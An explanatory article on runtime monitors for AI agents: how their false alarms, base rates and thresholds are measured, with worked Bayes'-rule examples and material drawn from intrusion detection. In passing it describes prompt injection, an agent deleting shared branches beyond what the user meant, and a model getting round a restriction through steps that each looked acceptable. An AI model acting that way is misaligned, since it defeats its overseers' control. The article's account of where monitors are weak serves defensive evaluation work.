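# False alarms, drift and poisoning in learned monitors for AI agents

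## What learned monitors for AI agents do and how their errors are measured

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a mail client. It works on real files and accounts, so its mistakes can do damage that a wrong answer in a chat window cannot. Companies that run agents increasingly use runtime monitors, which are separate systems that judge what an agent does and can raise an alarm or block an action. Many of these monitors are learned, meaning their builders fit them to records of past behaviour instead of writing every rule by hand.

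Researchers have built similar detectors for computer intrusions for decades, and three problems with those detectors also affect monitors for AI agents. Harmful events are rare, so most alarms can be false. Normal behaviour changes, so a detector trained on past behaviour becomes less accurate. Attackers can sometimes influence the data a detector learns from.

### A session and its record

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes a short session that starts when a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first asks to run the test suite in a shell, and three tests fail. It then opens the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and reruns the tests, which pass. Finally, it reports the fix to the user in a sentence, and the session ends because that reply requests no further tool.

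Each request is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The session has five tool calls (two test runs, two file reads and one edit). The model only produces the text, and the program around it runs the command and returns the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where the program appends every call and its output to a list and sends that list to the model at the next step. The session therefore produces an ordered log even if nobody plans to monitor it.

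The trajectory, which many researchers call a trace, is the log of the request, the tool calls and what the tools returned. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) write its steps as a sequence s₁, …, sₘ in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, where each step holds a tool name, the arguments and the returned observation. Their detectors differ mostly in how much of the trajectory they use. Some only count tool names, while others use the full text.

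A monitor should look in such a record for signs of dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take them. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what a command affects. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent opens (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which the company reported not seeing in practice at the time. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked for old branches to be cleaned up, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies.

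### Blocking an action and auditing a session

A monitor can block a tool call before it runs. In the auto mode that Anthropic describes, a language-model classifier checks a proposed action, and a refusal goes back to the agent, which can try something safer. File reads and edits inside the project folder pass without this check, so in the test-fixing session only the two shell commands would reach the classifier by default. OpenAI built a counterpart for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a replacement for the user's own approval when an action would leave the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent normally works.

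An auditing monitor scores the record of a session after it has ended. Abbasi and colleagues study this setting, using a detector that scores each finished session once and sends it to a human analyst if it raises an alarm. A correct alarm finds a hijacked session too late to prevent the hijacking, but the detector can use the whole sequence, which can matter a good deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for very long tasks got around a restriction through steps that could each look acceptable alone.

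The company's response falls between the two designs, since its new monitor follows the trajectory as it unfolds and can pause the session for the user to inspect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another intermediate design for training runs and evaluations, with the goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. That is quick for an audit, but an agent can issue many commands in that time.

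### The precedent of intrusion detection

Intrusion detection searches records of network traffic or computer activity for signs of an attack, and it has two classic approaches. Signature detection compares activity with a catalogue of known bad patterns. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a work on finding unapproved agents on company computers, includes about the simplest possible version, a detector that flags any program whose file name appears on a list. Such a detector takes little computing power and is easy to explain, but it misses whatever the list omits. Anomaly detection models normal activity and flags departures from it. *TRACE* (2026), which learns from graphs of benign activity, assumes that malicious activity departs measurably from what the detector learned as normal. Where that assumption holds, the detector can catch an attack that nobody has catalogued. However, it may give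 a low score to an attack that closely resembles ordinary work, or a high score to ordinary work that is unusual.

Agent monitoring resembles this work because it also examines logs in which attacks are probably rare and an adversary may control some of the content. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of sessions, and in their experiments one simple detector gave its largest weight to a feature whose value an attacker can set. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Skynet* that early network detectors inspected packets one at a time and missed attacks visible only over a long connection, and that the field later moved to judging whole flows. They argue that agent monitors should similarly move from judging single steps to judging whole workflows.

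Agent monitors have one advantage over monitors of network traffic, which is that an agent's trajectory usually begins with a statement of what the agent is supposed to do, while a network packet carries no such statement about its sender. A monitor can therefore compare an action with the user's request to check whether the user authorised it. When Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that received the tool calls without the user's messages, that version let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. OpenAI lets its reviewing agent approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. Authorisation is hard to judge, however. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent.

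### Three kinds of learned monitor

"Learning from logs" covers several quite different processes, and it matters which part of the monitor they change.

A detector trained only on normal traces is the direct descendant of anomaly detection. Zhang and colleagues took 4,494 benign agent runs and turned each into a graph, with steps as nodes and with edges for order, delegation and the flow of data. They trained a pair of neural networks, called encoders, to map each graph to a point in a mathematical space. Harmless variations of a run should land close to the original, and slightly broken versions, for instance with a retry loop that goes on too long, should land far away. They then grouped the benign points into 150 clusters. The anomaly score of a new run G is its squared distance to the nearest cluster centre:

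S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²

Here z(G) is the point for the run and cₖ is the centre of cluster k. The detector raises an alarm when S(G) exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that fewer than 1% of the benign training runs would exceed it. The encoder weights, cluster centres and threshold therefore all come from the logs, without any examples of harm. With one centre instead of 150, the detector lost roughly a third of its detections, because normal agent work comes in many forms.

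Zhang and colleagues' detector raised false alarms on five of 562 benign runs held back from training (0.89%). It caught 89% of the bad runs across three collections of attacks and failures. Its misses were most common among indirect prompt injections and the agent's own failures, which look most like normal work. However, the benign runs came from different datasets than the bad ones, so the detector may partly be separating runs by source rather than by harmfulness.

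A classifier trained on labelled traces learns from both harmful and harmless examples. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, fine-tuned a small open language model on 153,581 samples to sort misbehaviour from benign output. Much simpler models can also be used. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs are counts of each tool's use and ten features such as session length. In these classifiers, learning changes the weights and usually the threshold.

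Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of the attacked training sessions would raise an alarm. Skynet instead sets its threshold to give a fixed rate of false alarms on its training data, and the share of attacks it catches depends on that threshold.

The labels determine what such a classifier can learn. AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset that Abbasi and colleagues used for training, contains 4,000 plainly benign trajectories and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. It also contains failed attacks, which the researchers counted as negatives during training, though another team might reasonably have treated them differently. Labels also limit how well the classifier generalises. Yang and colleagues found that the gains from fine-tuning were largely limited to misbehaviour similar to the training examples and did not reliably extend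 to strategies the model had not seen in training.

The third kind is a language model that judges actions against written rules or stored examples. Anthropic's auto mode gives a general-purpose model a fixed set of instructions, more than twenty default rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a description of which servers and repositories the user trusts. Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Neither needs training on agent logs. People can apply what they learn from an incident by editing the text, without changing the model's weights.

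Other systems automate that editing. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the underlying model unchanged and turns users' reports of wrong decisions into short written policies, which it stores and retrieves for similar cases. One such policy permits professionals in confidential roles to share information that is already general or public. *AutoSpec* (2026) revises expert-written safety rules using evidence from running agents. These are self-updating monitors, meaning that their weights, rules or stored examples change in response to what they observe after deployment. The design is already in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail model at the security company Sangfor that went through six rounds of updates based on live traffic.

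### Counting errors

Any monitor with a yes-or-no output can produce two kinds of correct result and two kinds of error. The table below shows invented counts for 1,000 sessions, but the same layout works for single actions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful session | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| Harmless session | 40 false positives (FP) | 760 true negatives (TN) | 800 |
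| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alarm, TP / (TP + FN), here 180 of 200, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm, FP / (FP + TN), here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by harmful sessions, TP / (TP + FP), here 180 of 220, or about 82%.

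People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of alarms are false. In the table, 40 of the 220 alarms are false, about 18%, which is one minus precision. Yang and colleagues call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate", which a reader could easily take for the share of alarms that are false. Anthropic calls the miss rate the false-negative rate.

Most detectors produce a score and then a verdict. The threshold is the score at which the verdict becomes an alarm, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter threshold in the invented example leaves 140 true alarms and 8 false ones. The false-positive rate drops from 5% to 1%, but recall also drops, from 90% to 70%. A language model that answers in words can also supply a score. For one version of AlignmentCheck, Abbasi and colleagues used the probability that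 the model gave to the word "true" in its conclusion.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues reached 0.879, so it would rank about 88 in 100 such pairs correctly. At the threshold they fixed in training, it caught 77% of the attacked sessions and raised an alarm on 19% of the others. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations, of which only four gave a curve or a summary covering all thresholds.

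AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Recall is calculated from only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate from only the middle row, so neither changes if the number of harmful sessions falls from 200 to 20 with the same mix of easy and hard cases. The ROC curve plots these two rates, so the area under it does not change either.

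## Base rates: why most alarms can be false

Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 sessions in the invented table are harmful, instead of 200. With the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate, the monitor raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Precision falls from 82% to 27%, although the monitor is just as good at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

The general formula only requires some counting. A company monitors N sessions and a share π of them, the base rate, is harmful. The monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f. The πN harmful sessions produce rπN true alarms, and the (1 − π)N harmless sessions produce f(1 − π)N false alarms. Dividing true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

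precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that converts the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm. Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives a version that is often easier to use:

true alarms per false alarm = (r / f) × (π / (1 − π))

The ratio r/f is how many times as likely the monitor is to flag a harmful session as a harmless one. In the invented example it is 18, whatever the base rate. The other factor depends only on the sessions and is roughly π when harm is rare, so r/f has to be about 1/π for half of all alarms to be true. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor must be about 1,000 times as likely to flag a harmful session as a harmless one, which is hard to achieve.

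Ignoring π is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because testing 10,000 people produces about 100 false positives and one true positive.

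### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson applied the formula to a hypothetical small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that detailed logging would produce about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He also assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, but acknowledged that real figures were hard to get. From an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs, he estimated that an average intrusion affects about ten records. Two intrusions a day would therefore affect 20 of the 1,000,000 records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

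The estimate of ten records per intrusion weakens his case. If each intrusion touched only one record, the base rate would be ten times lower and an even larger share of alarms would be false.

Finally, Axelsson assumes that the installation has one security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms, especially if many are false. He had no computer security experiments on this, so he relied on studies of operators in industrial plants.

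If the detector has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), or about two thirds. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. We can check the last figure by counting. If the detector judges the records in groups of ten, it judges 100,000 events a day and raises about 100 false alarms and at most two true ones.

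Axelsson argues that one should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions, which is tiny, rather than with the number of harmless events that could have raised an alarm. The second comparison makes a false-positive rate of 0.1% sound excellent. He concludes that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than its recall does. In his installation, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct because almost everything is harmless.

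A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* compared this requirement with measured results. Several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors in one of the studies, had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would be true. A few others came close to the requirement, including the best signature detector in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA.

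However, he doubted that the DARPA figures would hold in the field. The evaluation used simulated traffic. The testers varied the attacks between training and test, but he suspected that they had not varied the background traffic. Such a test gives a detector few chances to raise false alarms on unfamiliar harmless activity.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more records while intrusions probably would not increase as quickly. The base rate of attacks on AI agents may well fall in the same way as companies give the agents more routine work, although automated attacks could raise it.

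### A fleet of 100,000 sessions

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate is 0.1%, 50 times Axelsson's. The company's monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These numbers are invented, but a monitor this good would outperform most of the monitors whose measured results appear below.

The monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful sessions. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless sessions, or 999. Of the 1,079 alarms, 80 are true, so precision is 7.4%. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

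| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Recall of 100% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 1,000 harmful sessions a day | 800 | 990 | 45% |

Catching every harmful session barely raises precision. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten raises it about as much as having ten times as many harmful sessions would.

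The alarms are still very informative. A session has a 0.1% chance of being harmful before the monitor runs, a 7.4% chance after an alarm, and about a 0.02% chance if there is no alarm. Whether 7.4% is good enough depends on how much harm a missed harmful session and a needless response would each do, which the formula does not cover.

### Measured monitors at low base rates

Researchers rarely test agent monitors on data in which attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

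The precision of the paper's logistic regression, which has an AUROC of 0.879, depends heavily on the base rate. About half of the test set was attacks, so roughly 80% of the alarms were true. If only 2% of sessions contained attacks, the same recall (77%) and false-positive rate (19%) would give a precision of 7.6%. An analyst would face about 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alarms for each true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%.

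A small neural network that reads the order of the tool calls raised fewer false alarms. It flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions, which gives a precision of 24% at the 2% base rate, but it also caught fewer attacks (68%).

Abbasi and colleagues measured the two error rates on all the data and put the 2% base rate into Bayes' rule, so they did not need a dataset with 2% attacks. In an earlier version of the study, they had discarded attacks until attacks made up the desired share of the data, which made the uncertainty interval for the logistic regression about two and a half times as wide. Using the formula seems clearly better, provided the rare attacks in real use are as easy to detect as those in the test set.

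Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report a similar drop for a different task, detecting silent failures, in which an agent leaves a customer-service task unfinished without producing any error. Their detector measures how far a run departs from known successful runs, using the agent's internal activations, its text and any tool errors. In their test data, 87% of all runs had failed, and 98% of the detector's alarms were true. With a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, they calculate that the share of true alarms would fall to 25% if one run in 20 failed and to 6% if one in 100 did. A stricter threshold raises these figures to 38% and 10%.

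*StepShield* is a benchmark for how early a monitor notices that a coding agent has gone beyond its task in a harmful way. Using it, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) found that a language model judging each step caught 95.4% of the harmful trajectories and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. They calculate that 60% of flagged trajectories would be harmful at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of harmful trajectories in their larger test collection. With the same error rates, Bayes' rule gives 15% at a base rate of 1% and 1.7% at 0.1%.

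They call the 8.1% failure rate realistic and deliberately conservative, because other published rates are higher. But two of the rates they cite come from benchmarks designed to provoke harmful behaviour, so those two are a poor guide to ordinary use.

The table below applies Bayes' rule to the error rates of three of these detectors. The "own test" column refers to the data on which researchers measured those rates.

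| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, own test | At 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool use and behaviour | 77% | 19% | 80% | 17% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Silent-failure detector | 63% | 10% | 98% | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | 95% | 5.6% | 94% | 47% | 15% | 1.7% |

The silent-failure detector has the highest precision on its own test data, but the judge has the highest whenever the monitors are compared at the same base rate. Precision figures from different test sets are therefore nearly useless for choosing between monitors unless they are first converted to the same base rate.

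These false-alarm rates are also uncertain because the test sets are small. The judge's 5.6% comes from six false alarms on 108 clean trajectories, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. Across that interval, its precision at a base rate of 1% could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%. The silent-failure detector's 10% comes from two false alarms on 21 successful runs.

A stricter limit on false positives takes more harmless sessions to verify. For half the alarms in the fleet of 100,000 sessions to be true, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor achieves this, a tester would need about 3,700 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues had 825 harmless sessions in their main test, and one of their detectors, which reads the full text of the record, flagged none of them. They put the upper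 limit on its false-positive rate at 0.4%. If the true rate were that high, about 16% of its alarms would be true at a base rate of 0.1%.

That detector is probably less impressive than it looks, because the benign and attacked trajectories in the synthetic dataset follow different templates. The token "2026" occurs in 74% of the benign training trajectories and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. A classifier can use differences like this to separate the two groups without learning anything about hijacking.

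### The mix of harmless sessions

The formula treats f as one number, but it is an average over different kinds of harmless session. If a share w of the harmless sessions are hard negatives, then

f = (1 − w) × f(ordinary) + w × f(hard)

The logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues flags 11.8% of plainly benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Hard negatives make up 27% of the harmless sessions in their test set, which gives the 19% average above. If 2% of sessions are attacks, precision is 11.7% when all the harmless sessions are plainly benign, 7.6% with the test set's mix, and 3.9% when they are all hard negatives. So the mix of harmless sessions can change precision threefold while the base rate, threshold and recall stay the same.

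The difference is even larger for Meta's AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two benchmarks. It caught 87% of the attacks in the first and 88% in the second, but flagged 31% of harmless sessions in the first and only 3.8% in the second. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 5.4% of its alarms would be real at the first benchmark's rates and 32% at the second's. The 32% is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, partly because the second benchmark has only 392 harmless sessions.

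A company therefore cannot assume that a published false-positive rate will apply to its own agents. An agent that mostly deletes old files or changes access permissions will produce more harmless sessions that look dangerous than one that summarises documents. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting false-positive rates separately for each class of harmless session, which seems to me a minimum standard for anyone publishing a precision figure.

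### How common harm is depends on what counts as harm

Nobody has a good measurement of the base rate for hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues report results for base rates from 1% to 10%, but the size of their test set determined the lower limit, so their choice of 1% isn't evidence that the rate is realistic. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements.

The best available data are on ordinary mistakes by coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software repositories. It used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer visibly objected. Most of these only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, but 1,372 damaged code, a project or an outside system. Eleven caused damage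 that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work.

These counts give very different base rates. The next table applies the fleet's monitor (80% recall, 1% false-positive rate) to each definition. The damage figures are upper limits because one session can contain several episodes.

| What counts as harmful | Share of sessions | Precision |
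|---|---|---|
| Anything to which the developer visibly objected | about 41% | 98% |
| Damage to code, a project or an outside system | at most 6.7% | at most 85% |
| Damage that is hard to reverse | at most 0.05% | at most 4% |

The same monitor could look nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which row of the table its owner has in mind. It would probably do even worse under the narrow definition than the table suggests, because that definition counts more than a thousand episodes of reversible damage as harmless, and these are the kind of hard negatives that a monitor tends to flag.

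The data are a limited guide to the base rate. They omit any problem that the developer did not notice or fixed without comment, which could easily include a successful hijacking. The developers had made their logs public, so they may not be typical. The severity labels are rough, since the labelling model agreed with human experts on severity in only 64% of a sample, and eleven is a small number of cases.

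A small error in the false-positive rate can cause a large error in a base rate calculated from alarms. If a share a of all sessions raises an alarm, rearranging the formula gives π = (a − f) / (r − f). In the fleet, a is 1.079%, and the correct false-positive rate of 1% gives a base rate of 0.1%. If the company believes the false-positive rate is 0.9%, it calculates a base rate of 0.23%, more than double the truth, and if it believes 1.1%, the result is negative. When harm is this rare, the number of alarms mostly reflects the false-positive rate, so the company has to investigate a random sample of sessions, including ones without alarms, to learn much about π.

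### Harmful sessions cluster

A single base rate for the whole fleet also hides differences between sessions. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 51.9% chance of containing visible misalignment if the previous session in the same repository did, and a 33.6% chance if it did not. (If these probabilities are stable, the overall share p of sessions with visible misalignment satisfies p = 0.519p + 0.336(1 − p), which gives the 41% in the table.) Part of this pattern may come from some developers objecting more readily than others, and the study does not show whether serious damage or attacks cluster in the same way.

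When harmful sessions cluster in one customer, that customer's alarms can be much more likely to be true than other alarms, even though the fleet's precision stays the same. Suppose all 100 harmful sessions belong to one customer, whose agents run 1,000 sessions a day. The monitor raises 80 true alarms and nine false ones on that customer's sessions, so precision there is 90%. The other customers' 99,000 sessions produce 990 false alarms and no true ones. The fleet's total is still 80 true and 999 false alarms. But once analysts confirm a few attacks on that one customer, they have good reason to treat its other alarms as probably true.

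Axelsson recognised that his argument is weaker when an intruder uses a stolen identity, because the intruder may affect far more than ten records and so give a detector more than one chance to notice. He thought his scenario still described a wide range of more immediate attacks, for which the defender has no long history of the intruder's behaviour.

### Comparing precision with the base rate

A monitor that flags sessions at random has r = f, so by Bayes' rule its precision equals the base rate, π. In the fleet, a precision of 7.4% is 74 times the base rate. In the silent-failure detector's test data, 87% of runs had failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. The detector's 98% precision is only about 1.1 times that.

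One monitor in *StepShield*, which searches for 847 text patterns, does hardly better than chance. It catches 86% of harmful trajectories but also flags 78% of clean ones. Felicia and colleagues calculate that at the base rate, where 8.1% of trajectories are harmful, its precision is 8.9%, meaning that 8.9% of its alarms are correct.

Monitors can also do worse than chance. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool output. It targets wrong answers, which are far more common than attacks. Judging by runs of the same tasks without the monitor, 30% to 45% of the answers it withheld from three open-weight models would have been wrong. The models' overall error rates were 43% to 55%, and the monitor's precision on each model was below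 that model's error rate.

On one of these models, the monitor reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55% to 31% by withholding more than half of all answers. Gurram calculates that withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share further, to 25%.

On GPT-4o-mini, answers withheld for repeated tool errors were wrong 85% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 56%. Answers withheld for unsupported numbers were wrong only 24% of the time, partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. These results relied on a crude text comparison to decide which answers were wrong. When Gurram rescored the runs with a stricter check of the tool calls and results, the combined monitor had a precision of 54%, below the overall error rate of 70%. Some of that gap may be noise, since about 15% of the labels differ between two identical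 runs of this model. Still, a precision of 54% would have looked good to anyone who did not know the error rate.

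## Counting false alarms per action, per session and per day

The monitor in the fleet example flagged 1% of harmless sessions. Many monitors judge single actions instead, and their developers may report the share of harmless actions flagged. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless actions raises far more false alarms than one that flags 1% of harmless sessions, because each session contains many actions. Readers therefore need to know the unit to interpret a false-positive rate.

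### From actions to sessions

Suppose a monitor flags a harmless action with probability f and checks n actions in a harmless session. If its errors are independent, it passes all n actions with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The next table uses f = 0.4%, about the rate Anthropic reports for its auto mode on real traffic. In the test-fixing session described earlier, the classifier would check only two shell commands.

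| Checked actions | Average number of false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

To keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 1% over 200 actions, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.005% per action, or one in 20,000.

Combining a per-action false-positive rate with a per-session base rate in Bayes' rule gives a badly wrong precision. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions and has a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action. Using 0.4% as the per-session rate gives a precision of 17%. If every session has 200 checked actions and false alarms are independent, the per-session rate is actually 55% and the precision is about 0.15%.

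### Repeated alarms with one cause

Real errors are not independent. Suppose a project's clean-up script deletes a temporary folder, and the monitor wrongly flags this as damage. It will probably raise the same false alarm whenever the script runs, because its input is nearly the same each time. Other projects may never trigger that alarm.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on the chance of at least one false alarm in a session that hold under any kind of dependence between actions. The chance is at least f and at most nf, or 100% if nf is larger. For 200 actions with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, the range is 0.4% to 80%. The chance is lowest when a few sessions contain all the false alarms and every action in them triggers one. It is highest when no session has more than one.

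In either case, the average number of false alarms per session is nf, which is 0.8 here. The share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags is this average divided by the average number of false alarms in a flagged session. If a flagged session contains eight false alarms on average, the monitor flags 10% of harmless sessions, not 55%.

The analysts' work also depends on how many different causes the false alarms have. If the fleet's 100,000 daily sessions average 20 checked actions each, the monitor raises about 8,000 false alarms a day. If each harmless habit sets off 100 of them, the analysts have about 80 separate causes to understand. In *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, Julisch describes intrusion detection systems that overload operators with thousands of alarms a day. He argues that operators should find and fix the root causes, and he groups related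 alarms to help find them. For an agent monitor, the fix might be an exception for the clean-up script, although an attacker who can change the script would also benefit from the exception.

Clustering also makes the workload less predictable. The fleet's monitor raised an average of 999 false alarms a day. The standard deviation of the daily total would be about 32 if the false alarms were independent, and about 220 if they arrived in independent batches of 50.

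Tests are also less informative when errors cluster within sessions. If a tester collects 10,000 harmless actions from 50 sessions and the errors cluster strongly, the sample may provide little more information than 50 independent observations.

### Setting a threshold for whole sessions

A company may want to guarantee that at most 10% of harmless sessions will raise any alarm. Applying the 10% limit to each step does not guarantee this. Li (2026) explains in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that if each of K steps has an error probability of at most α, the chance of at least one error can be as large as Kα. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, allows each step only α/K. For a 10% limit over 200 actions, that is 0.05% per action. The correction works however the errors depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when they tend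 to occur together.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a more direct method, calibrating on complete successful runs because the steps within a run are correlated. A monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm during a session exactly when the session's highest score exceeds it. A tester can therefore reduce each session to its highest score, which reflects any dependence between steps.

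*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents with split conformal calibration. One of its calibration sets contains 136 successful sessions from WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks. With a limit of α = 10%, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take n successful sessions that played no part in training the monitor. Here n = 136.
2. Score every step and keep the highest score from each session.
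3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 137 × 0.9 = 123.3, so k = 124.
4. Set the threshold just above that score. At most 12 of the 136 calibration sessions can then raise an alarm.

If the next successful session comes from the same source as the calibration sessions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 137 places in the ranking. Thirteen of these places are above the 124th score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 13/137, or 9.5%. This assumes that the sessions are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information about their scores.

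This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The company has only one, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10%. To reduce this risk, the tester can use an upper confidence bound. For each possible threshold, the tester counts the calibration sessions that would raise an alarm and calculates an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate, for example with 95% confidence. The tester then picks the most sensitive threshold whose upper limit is within the promised rate.

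The extra confidence makes the monitor less sensitive. In one of Gao's experiments, with 100 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the 95% bound allowed only four cases above the threshold, while the conformal rule would have allowed nine.

Both methods need a minimum number of harmless sessions. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is α, the chance that n independent harmless sessions all stay below it is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is within a given limit, a tester therefore needs at least 29 harmless sessions for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With fewer, no finite threshold qualifies and the monitor never raises an alarm. Limiting the fleet to an average of one false alarm a day would require a rate of about one in 100,000 sessions, and verifying that rate would take roughly 300,000 harmless sessions.

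### Tests that remain valid at every step

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, let evidence accumulate over the session instead of looking for one extreme score. They start from a verifier, a model that scores each step of an agent's work, and ask whether the scores so far look more like those of failing sessions or of successful ones:

Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | failing) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | successful)

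M starts at 1. In a successful session, its expected value after the next step equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would make the average outcome worth more than $1. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α in a successful session is at most α, however long the session lasts. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the per-session false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

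Suppose each step has a 2% chance of looking suspicious in a successful session and a 10% chance in a failing one, independently of the other steps. A suspicious step multiplies M by 5, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Two suspicious steps at the start bring M to 25, which is above the threshold of 20 and raises an alarm. But after 50 ordinary steps, M has fallen to about 0.014, and reaching 20 would take five suspicious steps in a row. This simple version is therefore slow to flag a session that goes wrong late, as a hijacked session might. A ratio fitted to sessions that change partway through could do better.

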